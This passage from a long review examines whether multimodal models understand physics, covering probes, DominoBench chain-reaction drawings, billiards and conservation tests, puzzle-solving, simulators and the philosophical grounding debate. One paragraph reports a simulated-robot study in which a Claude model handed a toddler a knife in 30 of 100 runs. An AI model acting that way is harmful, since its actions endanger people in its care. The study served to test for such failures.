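As a control, they repeated the swap with an unrelated picture that had the same answer as the first one. In the early and middle layers, the twin's activations moved the scores towards the twin's answer more often than the control did. At the last layer tested, the effect was less consistent. Probes could still extract some of the answers from late layers where the swap no longer had a consistent effect. This is direct evidence that a model can carry information in layers where it no longer uses it.

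The swap replaces everything about the picture at once, so in the first layers it is almost the same as showing the model the other picture. A more precise test would change only the direction that a probe had found and check how the model's answer changes. For the rolling ball, researchers could take a video that ends with the ball 20 cm from the edge, shift only the part of the activations that encodes the distance until the probe reads 35 cm, and ask the model whether the ball falls. If the answer changed to "it stops", the model would be using the distance it had encoded.

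### What a successful probe adds

If a probe on the vision encoder can separate possible clips from impossible ones, the encoder probably isn't the cause of the model's wrong answers, and better training of the later parts might fix them. In a modest example, Kim and colleagues' language model, which took its input from V-JEPA, beat other open models on MVP, but its 58.1% was far below the 95.0% that a probe on V-JEPA reached. The probe's task was easier, since it only involved classifying clips as plausible or implausible.

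A model can also answer wrongly because it hasn't yet computed the answer, rather than because it fails to use an answer it already holds. In one example, Xu and colleagues asked models which side of a picture had more red circles among partly hidden shapes. Before the models reasoned in writing, probes could not reliably extract the answer, and the models got both pictures right in only 21.0% of pairs. With reasoning, the probes improved, and the models got both pictures right in 61.8% of pairs.

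A successful probe can't show which rule a model follows. If balls near the edge usually fall in the training clips, a probe that extracts only the distance to the edge will predict most falls correctly. It will fail on the table that is 15 cm longer if its training clips don't include that table, and so would a model that relied on the same cue. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, either. Ballout and colleagues found no signal on IntPhys 2 in the vision encoders of multimodal models, while Punzo and colleagues found a clear signal on the same videos with different models and a more powerful probe.

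## Which step fails: seeing, predicting or acting?

To move a glass out of the path of a rolling ball, a person has to see where both are, predict where the ball will go, and put the glass somewhere else. A multimodal model can fail at any of these steps, and a wrong answer rarely shows which one. Researchers can use probes to look for the failure inside the model, or they can do one of the steps for the model and check whether its answers improve.

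### A chain reaction that depends on one number

*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) does this with drawings of chain reactions. Each drawing shows a scene at rest, from the side, on a visible grid, with two to six people labelled by letter. Person A pushes a ball, which sets off three to five mechanisms, such as a ledge, a pit, a pendulum, a row of dominoes or a seesaw with spikes. The question is always "Who dies if A pushes the ball?", and a person dies if any moving solid object touches them. A physics simulator works out what happens.

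The 854 drawings form 427 minimal pairs. The two drawings in a pair differ in one measurement, such as the width of a pit, by one to three grid steps. That difference changes whether one person, the deciding person, lives or dies, and leaves everyone else's fate unchanged. The software rejected any pair in which a small change to the friction, bounciness or simulator's time step altered who died.

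In one pair, a small ball at the end of the chain drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw. Spikes on that arm hang over C, who is lying on the ground, and a stone counterweight sits on the other arm. When the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide, the ball outweighs it and the spikes come down on C, but when it is 1.50 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't tip.

To predict this, a model has to compare turning effects, which are weights multiplied by their distance from the pivot. Under the rules supplied with each drawing, stone weighs 2.5 per square of area, so a stone ball with a radius of half a square would weigh 2.5 × π × 0.5² ≈ 1.96. If it landed one square from the pivot, its turning effect would also be 1.96. That would tip the empty seesaw in one of the twins, which resists with a turning effect of about 1.85. If a wider counterweight raised the resistance above 1.96, the seesaw would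 not tip and C would live.

Models answered each question at four levels of help, in a fresh conversation each time:

1. No hint. The model gets the drawing, the rules and the question, along with an instruction to work through the chain and check any quantity that could change the outcome.
2. A nudge to consider the quantitative details in the picture.
3. A pointer to the deciding step. For the seesaw, it tells the model to consider whether the ball in the bucket can outweigh the counterweight.
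4. The calculation that settles that step, with the quantities it needs, including some that a still picture can't show. The hint never gives the answer.

Claude Opus 5.5 got both seesaw drawings wrong without hints. It predicted that C would survive in the drawing where C dies, and die in the other. With the calculation, it got both right.

### What the hints changed

Ferrara tested 30 models, which could reason in writing but couldn't use tools. All of them answered a subset of 62 pairs, and the table gives the results for eight. "Both twins" means the model correctly predicted what would happen to everyone in both drawings.

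| Model | Deciding person, no hint | Deciding person, with calculation | Both twins, no hint | Both twins, with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 72% | 82% | 34% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71% | 92% | 34% | 56% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 70% | 83% | 34% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 69% | 85% | 24% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 91% | 13% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 57% | 90% | 16% | 52% |
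| Muse Glimmer 30B (open) | 55% | 80% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (open) | 52% | 50% | 3% | 8% |

On the full set of 427 pairs, no model got the deciding person right in more than 75% of drawings without hints, or both twins right in more than 40% of pairs. The four Claude models that answered every question scored 57–61% on the deciding person, not far above the 50% they would get by always giving the same answer. They gave identical answers to both twins in 50–69% of pairs. They were also overconfident. In 63–76% of drawings, they put the deciding person's chance of dying at either at least 80% or at most 20%, but only 59–63% of those predictions were right.

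When given the calculation, the leading models got the deciding person right in 80–92% of drawings. Their predictions for the whole scene improved less. In the full set, for example, GPT-6.1-Sol went from 75% to 81% on the deciding person but stayed at 62% for getting everyone's fate right. The share of drawings in which it got the deciding person right but someone else wrong therefore rose from 13% to 19%. The calculation covers one step, and the model still has to work out the others.

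Some mechanisms stayed hard even with the calculation. The Claude models scored 84–100% on seesaws and pits, but only 61–68% on pendulums and 71–72% on jumps. The calculation for those last two has two branches (for example, the ball either clears a wall or hits it), and the models often failed to follow it through.

Ferrara's overall ranking gives these two mechanisms more than half the weight. For each mechanism, it converts the accuracy *a* on the deciding person into a skill of 2*a* − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect score. The ranking combines the seven skills with a weighted geometric mean, so failing one mechanism completely lowers a model's score sharply. The weights are based on how often the four Claude models failed when they had the calculation, which gives an advantage to models with different weak points. GPT-5.6-Sol ranks first with the calculation because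 of its results on pendulums and jumps. Ferrara reports that equal weights barely change the order.

### Better eyesight would not have helped much

A model might fail because it misreads the drawing, for instance by reading a counterweight of 1.50 squares as 1.25. To test this, Ferrara replaced the drawing with a written description that gave the exact coordinates of every object. The table shows how often three Claude models correctly identified the deciding person with each kind of input.

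| Model and input | No hint | Nudge | Pointer | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, drawing | 59% | 60% | 65% | 91% |
| Opus 5.5, coordinates | 64% | 60% | 68% | 86% |
| Sonnet 5.5, drawing | 58% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| Sonnet 5.5, coordinates | 60% | 66% | 70% | 86% |
| Haiku 5.5, drawing | 57% | 59% | 59% | 82% |
| Haiku 5.5, coordinates | 60% | 53% | 61% | 79% |

Without hints, exact coordinates raised scores by 2 to 5 points. With 124 drawings, a score near 60% is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the true gain could be zero. The pointer clearly helped only Sonnet. Giving the models the calculation raised scores by 19 to 32 points compared with no hint. With that hint, Opus 5.5 scored 91% from the drawing, so it can read the drawing well enough when told what to do with the numbers.

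These results suggest that the Claude models mostly fail to find the deciding quantity and compute it. The results are less informative about other models. The GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models, which did best without hints, weren't tested on the version with coordinates, so misreading could explain some of their errors. Small open models improved little even when told which calculation to do, so they apparently can't carry it out.

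The largest hint also explains the method and supplies the inputs, including speeds, and Ferrara did not test the two separately. A model that knew the method but couldn't estimate the ball's speed would show the same jump.

The rules do allow a model to work out some of these speeds. They say that the first ball starts at 1.5 squares per second, that balls roll without slipping and that gravity is 9.81 squares per second squared. A solid ball in a two-dimensional world is a disc, and a rolling disc has a third of its energy of motion in its spin. If it rolls down a ramp that drops by a height h, its speed v satisfies

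v² = 1.5² + (4/3) × 9.81 × h

For a drop of one square, v ≈ 3.9 squares per second. If the ball then flies off a ledge two squares high, it falls for √(2 × 2/9.81) ≈ 0.64 seconds and lands about 2.5 squares away. This is school physics, and the leading models solve far harder problems. But other inputs, such as how far a notched ball has turned when it reaches someone's head, depend on thresholds that Ferrara calibrated in the simulator and that nobody could be expected to find by looking.

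### Would people do any better?

Ferrara did not test people, so the unaided scores are hard to judge. The drawings are deliberately close calls. If the ledge in the example were one grid step higher, the ball would land about 2.65 squares away instead of 2.5. Overestimating the ball's speed by 6% would shift the landing point by the same amount. A person who roughly simulated the scene in their head would often get such a case wrong, just as people misjudged about a third of the block towers in Battaglia and colleagues' study.

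So a score of 60% on the deciding person isn't a sign that a model lacks everyday physical expectations. The people whose fate isn't a close call are a better test of those expectations, and the Claude models judged them correctly 85–90% of the time without hints. Some of these people are probably easy to judge, though, such as the pusher, who stands behind the ball.

People could also do the calculation with a pencil, and the models could reason in writing. DominoBench is therefore closer to a test of textbook physics applied to a picture, but the model must also notice which physics is relevant. In a written exercise, the author has already chosen the relevant quantities. QuantiPhy also does this in part, because its questions name the quantity to measure.

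The scenes are flat line drawings on a grid, which limits the conclusion about eyesight in particular. Positions are easier to read on a grid than in a photograph with shadows, perspective and clutter, so a model that passes the eyesight check here could still fail it on photographs of real scenes.

### Billiards with the formula supplied

In a billiards test, the model gets the speed and the formula from the start. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BilliardPhys-Bench*, used software to draw tables with seven numbered balls. An arrow shows which way the cue ball moves, and a number in the corner gives its speed. The instructions explain that a ball with starting speed v stops after

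v² ÷ (2 × 0.002 × 9.8)

A ball that starts at 0.2 metres per second therefore rolls about 1.02 metres, half the length of the table. From this one picture, the model predicts which balls and walls the cue ball will hit over the next one to five seconds, and where every ball will end up.

GPT-5.5 averaged 74.4% on the ball collisions and 90.3% on the walls, where an answer counts only if it names exactly the right set. This fits the DominoBench result that strong models can use a physical rule when given it. GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7% on ball collisions, while GPT-5.4-Pro, a version set to reason for longer, averaged 78.0% using about eight times as many tokens. GPT-5.4 therefore failed at the prediction step largely because it did too little reasoning.

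Wang and colleagues attribute many of the errors to "stasis bias", a tendency to predict that nothing will collide when the outcome is hard to work out. This doesn't explain a score as low as 15.7%. The researchers chose the friction so that about half of the scenes have no collision. A model that always answered "no collision" would be right about every ball in those scenes and most of the balls in the others. Unless the score counts only real collisions, GPT-5.4 must have made some other mistake.

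They also found that two models with poor collision scores, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, predicted the balls' final positions well. Opus 4.7 scored 77.9% on positions after one second and 20.0% on collisions. Wang and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model can predict a plausible final state without identifying the events that lead to it.

A simpler explanation is that most of the balls never move. An answer counts as correct if it is within one ball's radius. If the cue ball hits nothing, the other six of the seven balls stay where they are, so a model that copied their positions from the picture would get 6 ÷ 7 ≈ 86% right. The two best models scored 88% and 87% for positions after one second, so on short time spans the task may mostly measure how well a model reads coordinates off a picture. A fairer score would count only the balls that move.

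### Does the amount change when you pour it?

Some physical questions need no arithmetic. If someone pours juice from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, the amount stays the same. Psychologists, following Jean Piaget, call this understanding "conservation". Piaget found that children acquire it gradually.

*Vision Language Models Know Law of Conservation without Understanding More-or-Less* (Luo, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) reported early results that looked promising. Across 365 conservation experiments, models were generally good at tasks with a transformation, such as pouring, but tended to fail when they had to compare quantities without one. This was odd, because a model that can't tell more from less shouldn't know that an amount has stayed the same.

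Two years later, some of the same researchers added a control that explains the earlier result. In standard conservation tasks the amount never changes, so a model that always answers "the same" appears to understand. For *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) filmed 192 videos about the number of coins, the length of straws, the size of playdough and the volume of liquid, and paired each with a matching video in which the quantity did change. Each question has three options, such as "the upper row has more", "the lower row has more" and "they are the same", so chance is 33.3%.

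The team tested 112 models, whose average accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%, with most only slightly above chance. Most models scored 40–80% on the unchanged videos and 10–40% on the changed ones, and those that did better on the unchanged videos tended to do worse on the changed ones (a correlation of −0.51). Of the 112 models, 82 answered correctly for both videos in fewer than 10% of pairs, while random guessing would do so in 11%.

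Average scores can be misleading here too. A model that answered "the same" to every question would score 100% on one half of the questions and 0% on the other. Its overall score of 50% would be higher than that of most of the 112 models. Six people who answered a sample of the questions got 98.35% right.

The models did no better with more frames (up to 16 per video), with prompts that encouraged them to think about the transformation, or with the most informative frames chosen by people. When tested without the real images, they had a strong tendency to answer "the same". On the balanced set, they did worse with the images than without them.

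The questions require no calculation, so a failure to calculate can't explain the errors. The final picture shows both rows of coins, which a model can count, and both straws, so a failure to follow the motion can't explain the errors on those questions either. Only the volume and size questions require the model to follow what happened. The models may have failed to compare what they saw, or they may have answered from the expectation that amounts don't change. The 112 models date from early 2026 at the latest, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems that did best on DominoBench.

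### Solving a puzzle without predicting it

To test whether a model can act, a task has to require more than an answer. One example is the Virtual Tools game, which *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, 2019) introduced as a test for people. The player has to get a red object into a green goal by choosing one of three tools, placing it somewhere in the scene and switching the physics on. The tool might fall onto a lever or block a ball. If the attempt fails, the player tries again. People solve a large range of these puzzles in a handful of attempts.

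Allen (2026), in *Acting Without Knowing*, used puzzles of this kind on multimodal models and measured three abilities in the same models on the same tasks:

- Planning: the model places a tool to change what happens, sees the result and revises the placement.
- Prediction: the model says what its own proposed action will do.
- Transfer: the model predicts the results of actions it hasn't tried.

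The models sometimes solved puzzles with quite different goals, but when their actions succeeded, they often predicted the consequences wrongly. They transferred what they had learned to new actions only partly, and less consistently than people did. The relationship between these three abilities also varied from model to model. A benchmark that recorded only solved puzzles would have captured only the first of these results, and Allen argues that tests should measure the three abilities together.

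A model can succeed at a task without being able to predict what its actions will do, partly because it gets several attempts at the task but only one at a prediction. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Feedback makes this easier still. Suppose the model has to place a block to stop a rolling ball before it reaches the edge of a table. If the ball rolls past the block on the left, the model can move the block left and try again. This rule will solve the puzzle after a few tries, and it includes nothing about friction or speed. The puzzle also has many solutions, because a block anywhere in the ball's path keeps the ball on the table. But to predict where the ball ends up, the model has to know how hard the ball hits the block and how far it bounces back.

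A player can also choose a good action directly from how a scene looks. *On the learning mechanisms in physical reasoning* argues that predicting how objects will move may not be necessary for every physical reasoning task, and that direct intuition about the solution is enough for some. This resembles the "near the edge" shortcut, applied to actions.

The success is real under any of these explanations. People can catch a ball without being able to say where it will land. But the working definition of understanding requires answers that extend to new interventions, and a model that finds a solution by correcting its misses doesn't meet that condition, because it would have to start again if someone tilted the table. Training can produce the same problem. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* found that models trained on one physical task, even by acting in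 it, didn't reliably carry the skill over to related ones.

Models can also fail in the opposite way, seeing the scene correctly but acting wrongly. *ROSE* (2026) gives models a scene and asks them either to count certain objects or to act on them by giving their coordinates. People do both almost perfectly. Some models counted correctly but then picked the wrong set of objects, for example by choosing objects outside the permitted region or acting when no valid target was left. Trouble with writing coordinates didn't account for the gap between counting and acting.

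Seeing is harder when a model controls a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rates don't describe normal use. The comparison is still informative because each model had the same knowledge of toddlers and knives in both versions.

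Despite these failures, the same researchers note that OpenAI's Astra has beaten specialised robot models at handling objects, and that Google's Argon taught a humanoid robot to play cornhole, a game of throwing bags at a hole in a board. Testing models in scenes they haven't practised in would help to show how far such skills extend. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), models practise each of ten tasks five times with a simulated humanoid, keep only the notes and code they wrote, and are then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

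### Does a simulation count as understanding?

If prediction is the weak step, a physics simulator could do it for the model. *SIMPACT* (2025) does this for robots. The software builds a simulation of the scene from one picture with depth measurements. The model proposes an action, receives the simulated result and revises the action before the robot moves. With no extra training, this system did better than existing general-purpose robot models on five real tasks with rigid and soft objects.

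Raw simulator output is hard for a language model to use because it lists every object's position at every instant. In *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, Memery and Subr (2026) therefore had a language model write small programs that detect events, such as "ball rolls over obstacle", and turn the numbers into a short list of events. They kept a program if simulations with similar motion got similar event lists and it detected something the earlier programs missed. Models reasoned better from the event lists than from the raw numbers.

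A more ambitious approach is to have the model write the rules too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that come without instructions, so a player has to find out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning. Scores compare the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% without this method and 95.4% with it. The team reran any game that scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raises the figure somewhat but doesn't explain the whole gain. The games aren't about physics, though the method could apply to it.

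DominoBench did not allow tools. Without hints, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the deciding person in 61% of the drawings. The same model had written most of the code that generated and simulated the benchmark's scenes, on top of an existing physics library, so it could probably have done much better by copying a drawing into code and running it. Ferrara did not test this. The scores therefore measure what models can work out in writing. They may understate what the models can do with a computer, and many people now use them that way.

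Whether using a simulator counts as understanding depends partly on whether we assess the model alone or the model and simulator together. The working definition doesn't require a particular method, and Battaglia and colleagues propose that people also run simulations in their heads. Suppose a model copies a table, a ball and a raised lip into a simulator and reports that the ball stays on. Its answer depends on the physical state, ignores the colour of the tablecloth and would change correctly if the lip were removed. The model and simulator together therefore meet all three conditions.

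However, the people who wrote the simulator supplied the physics, and the model decided what to put in it. DominoBench suggests this is the skill models most often lack, since noticing that a scene depends on a counterweight is much like knowing to include the counterweight in the simulation. In ARC-AGI-3 the model contributes more, because it has to discover the rules from the results of its own actions.

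A simulator may not give a model any reason to doubt the result. If the model leaves out the table's lip, the simulated ball rolls off, and a person who saw that result would look at the table again. Using the simulator also doesn't necessarily improve the model. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the results of running code reach a model mostly as text in its current conversation, and they change the model itself only if developers later train it on them.

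Researchers could test whether a model makes its own predictions by giving it a faulty simulator. With friction set to zero, the simulated ball would never slow down, so it would roll off both the short table and the longer one, where the video shows it losing speed. A model that makes its own predictions should detect the mismatch between the simulation and the video. One that only repeats the simulator's output would answer that the ball falls off both tables.

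## Can physical understanding arise from text, images and video alone?

A robot can push a ball and see what happens, but most multimodal models receive only text, images and video. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such material can ever be enough for physical understanding. Part of the disagreement is about meaning, which no test score can settle. The rest is about what each kind of training adds, which researchers have started to measure.

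In a test, an answer counts as grounded if it changes when the scene changes. Philosophers use "grounded" in a stronger sense, to ask whether a model's word "ball" refers to balls at all or whether only the people reading its answers make that connection.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described what he called the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his example of someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown symbols, and nothing in the book connects a symbol to the thing it stands for.

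In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog Skywritings, Harnad estimates that a person with about 1,000 directly grounded words could learn the rest of the dictionary from definitions. A word is directly grounded for someone who can recognise and handle the thing it names. Harnad says that a text-only model has no such words, but that a robot that learned by itself to recognise and handle things might.

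A model trained on video meets half of this condition. It can learn to tell a ball from a box, so it isn't confined to definitions, but it can't pick up the ball or change what happens in the next frame. Harnad leaves open how many senses and what kind of body direct grounding needs, so it is unclear how far he would count recognition alone as grounding.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument in 2020 with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers stranded on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both people, although it has never seen a coconut or a tree.

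Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail at practical questions, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models now often give plausible answers to such questions, which counts against that prediction. Bender and Koller also argue that the octopus's messages have no meaning of their own, however good they are.

If Bender and Koller's octopus also had a camera on the beach, it could match "coconut" with the round thing that drops from trees and learn how coconuts fall. But Bender and Koller define meaning through communicative intent, or what a speaker wants to get across, and video doesn't supply that. On their definition, the octopus's messages would probably still mean nothing. That matters less for physics, because an octopus that could predict where any coconut would land, even after someone moved the tree, would come close to meeting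 the working definition of understanding, even if its messages meant nothing.

In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk, Ari Holtzman and colleagues argue that models should learn language through perception and through interaction with the physical and social world. A video model has perception, and its training videos may show people acting and talking, but the model gets no response to anything it does.

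### Meaning from causes and history

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even text-only models can solve the grounding problem. They list five things that researchers call grounding. Four of them link one representation to another, for example a word to a mental image or to an entry in a database, which leaves the person with the Chinese dictionary no better off. The fifth, referential grounding, links a representation to the thing itself. They set two conditions for it:

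1. An internal state carries information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected that state because carrying the information helped the system succeed.

The selection condition makes error possible. Hearts exist today because past hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, so a heart that doesn't pump is failing at its function. Similarly, a brain cell that evolved to detect edges is wrong when it fires and there is no edge.

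A text-only model gets its information about the world through the people who wrote the text, just as most people learn about uranium from others. Companies train chatbots further to prefer factually accurate answers. This strengthens internal states that help produce true statements, and whether a statement is true depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that learning to predict text can be enough to strengthen such states in narrow domains. For example, a model that predicts moves in a board game does better if it keeps track of the pieces.

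They conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient. A model that takes in pixels may represent only patterns of pixels unless its training selected for more.

A video model easily meets the information condition, because light from the ball reached the camera. Selection is harder to establish. A model that tracks a ball behind a screen will predict better when the ball reappears, so V-JEPA's training could select for a state that tracks the ball, much as in the board game. But when Hristov and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2, its surprise fitted a model that follows a falling ball and mostly ignores the platform beneath it. On this account, V-JEPA 2 might represent the ball's motion without representing solidity. To check, researchers would have to alter the state that seems to track the ball and see whether the model's prediction changes accordingly.

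Harnad, who says he only skimmed an early version of the paper, replied that it addresses something other than what he meant. He argues that some words can get their meaning from other people's words, but not all of them can, or the learner only goes from one word to another, as in a dictionary. Coelho Mollo and Millière later conceded, in a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, that a text-only model's complete dependence on human reports is a substantial difference from living things. Video weakens Harnad's objection because it records objects, such as a ball, rather than describing them in words. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved.

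Another objection, from a commenter on the 2026 post, is that a thermometer tracks temperature but understands nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves say that grounded states are probably not enough for understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Referential grounding achieves little for physics by itself, since a model's "ball" could refer to balls even if the model predicts that they will roll through walls.

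The two sides come closest to agreeing about robots. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on images, language and movement together. Some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that work. Such a robot also comes closer than any text or video model to meeting Harnad's requirements.

### What text alone teaches

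In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models nine written tasks about everyday physics. The models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and received no images. Two of the tasks come from the older benchmarks Newton and PROST. One Newton question is whether a clothes hamper or an ice cream should go at the top of a backpack, and one PROST question is whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack. Han and colleagues made minimal pairs from these questions by swapping "top" for "bottom" or "easier" for "harder". In the other seven tasks, the two items in a pair describe different scenes, such as a hollow rubber duck that floats when dropped into a bath and a heavy iron chain that sinks when dropped into a swimming pool.

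On average, the models answered both twins correctly in 81% of pairs, compared with 25% for random guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they couldn't tell the twins apart, they could distinguish about 75% of the pairs. If they gave both twins the same answer in those cases, they could distinguish 81%. Either way, text teaches a model a lot about which things float, break, melt or topple.

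The wording may help the models, though. "Heavy" is associated with sinking and "hollow" with floating, so a model could pass the example above without understanding density. Pairs with a heavy log, which floats, and a small pebble, which sinks, would catch that shortcut. For the seven tasks they wrote themselves, the researchers also put two solved examples in each prompt, because the models did too badly without them. None of the nine tasks involves predicting where a moving object will end up.

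### A physics component inside language models

Han and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether language models have separate parts for different kinds of thinking, as human brains do. They used 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they gave every neuron a score:

score = (activation on one twin − activation on the other) × (effect of a small change in the neuron on the answer)

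Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for the duck and 1 for the chain, and each extra unit raises the model's preference for "floats" by 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron whose activation differs between the two objects but doesn't affect the answer scores zero.

They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, about 1,300 to 2,500 per model, and disrupted them while the model did a different task. They disrupted each neuron by replacing its activation with the one it would have had on the other twin, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

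| Disrupted neurons come from | Points lost on other tasks of the same kind | Points lost on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Disrupting the physical-reasoning neurons hurt performance on other physical tasks about four times as much as on non-physical tasks. The models still wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions about the physics. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because changing the neurons changed the answers.

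The separation is much weaker than for language, and some of it may come from the test materials. The seven physical tasks that the researchers wrote share one prompt template, which could lead a model to use the same neurons for all of them, as could shared vocabulary. Han and colleagues answer that GPT-2, an old model that can't do the reasoning tasks, separates language from everything else but doesn't separate the kinds of reasoning. This is some evidence against those explanations, though GPT-2 probably also represents word meanings less well. They report that the pattern also held under other controls for similar wording.

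The experiment doesn't show what the physical neurons compute, because a store of facts such as "iron sinks" would produce the same results as a small simulator.

### What pictures add

Early evidence suggested that some physical knowledge needs pictures. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, asked models which of two objects is heavier. OPT, a text-only model with 175 billion parameters, scored 50.2%, about chance. CLIP and BLIP, two much smaller models trained to match pictures with captions, scored 73% and 84%. When the researchers trained three models from scratch on the same captions, the one also given the pictures scored 67%, while the other two scored 50–51%.

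These CLIP scores have a flaw. The researchers tested which object's description was closer to "a photo of a heavy object", repeated the test with other adjectives, and reported the best score. A small version of CLIP scored 65.2% with "heavy" but 35.6% with "light-weight". If a model picks the same object whichever word it gets, its two scores must add up to 100%, and these add up to 100.8%. So this version may have learned nothing about weight. Li and colleagues attribute the low score to the ambiguity of "light", which is also associated with pictures of lamps. Testing the larger models with both words would show whether their lead is real.

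Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, made a broader comparison of 30 models. Their benchmark has more than 1,700 items about sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell. Most are four-option questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn. In four cases they could compare a text-only model with a multimodal model built on it.

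| Text-only model | Score | Multimodal model built on it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 45.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL 7B | 51.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL 72B | 63.9% |

Visual training added 2.3 points on average. The gain appears in all four pairs, so it probably isn't luck, but it is small next to the 24-point gap between the worst and best text-only models in the table. Qwen-Max, a text-only model, had the best score on the questions about vision, at 61.1%, while its multimodal counterpart, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 55.3%.

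The benchmark contains no pictures, so it measures how visual training affects a model's general knowledge, not how well the model uses a picture it is given. Few of the questions are about physics, though some cover weight, hardness and elasticity. People scored 86.0% and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.0%, with nearly all of the gap coming from the vision questions. On hearing, touch, taste and smell, Claude scored 91.6% and people 88.0%. The hardest questions involved turning, folding or cutting shapes, or picturing the position of a body.

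Some of the missing knowledge can come from text. When Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o mini on part of the benchmark, its score on the rest rose from 58.2% to 79.3%. Some of that gain may come from learning the conventions of the answer key, since the trained model got 100% on questions about properties of colours, compared with 66% for people. The same training method did not significantly help the Qwen2 models. All the models date from the GPT-4o generation or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

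### Is video the missing ingredient?

Video is a more promising source of physical understanding than still pictures because it shows motion. Su and colleagues start from the fact that babies show expectations about hidden objects before their first birthday. They trained a V-JEPA model on video from children's head cameras. If the kind of video matters most, this model should do well with little data. If the amount matters most, V-JEPA 2 should do far better, because it trained on about 3,700 times as many hours. On IntPhys 2, the model trained on children's video scored 50% and V-JEPA 2 scored 52%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough, and suggest adding information about the child's own movements.

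Someone who believes in scale has several replies:

- The children's video was scarce. Each child wore the camera for only about two hours a week. A baby who is awake for ten hours a day sees nearly eight times as much in a single year as the 472 hours in the whole collection.
- The four models in the comparison differ in size and training method as well as in data. The one trained on the children's video has 215 million parameters and V-JEPA 2 has 654 million.
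- A test that every model fails can't rank their training. With 506 pairs of videos, guessing would score between about 46% and 54% in 19 tests out of 20, and all four scores are in that range.
- On the easier IntPhys test, V-JEPA scored above 70% on every property after 128 hours of distinct video and 98% overall after full training, so more data seems to have helped.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that the data were scarce and that a larger collection of the same kind might help. They also did not test their suggestion about movement. One way to test it would be to train two models of the same size on the same video, giving only one of them the camera wearer's movements as well. If only that model improved on IntPhys 2, the case for action would be much stronger. However, *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* describes models that learned by acting and still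 didn't reliably carry the skill over to related tasks.

### Two meanings of "emerge"

Researchers often say that physical understanding "emerges" in a model. They may mean that nobody trained the model for it, or that it appears abruptly once models reach a certain size.

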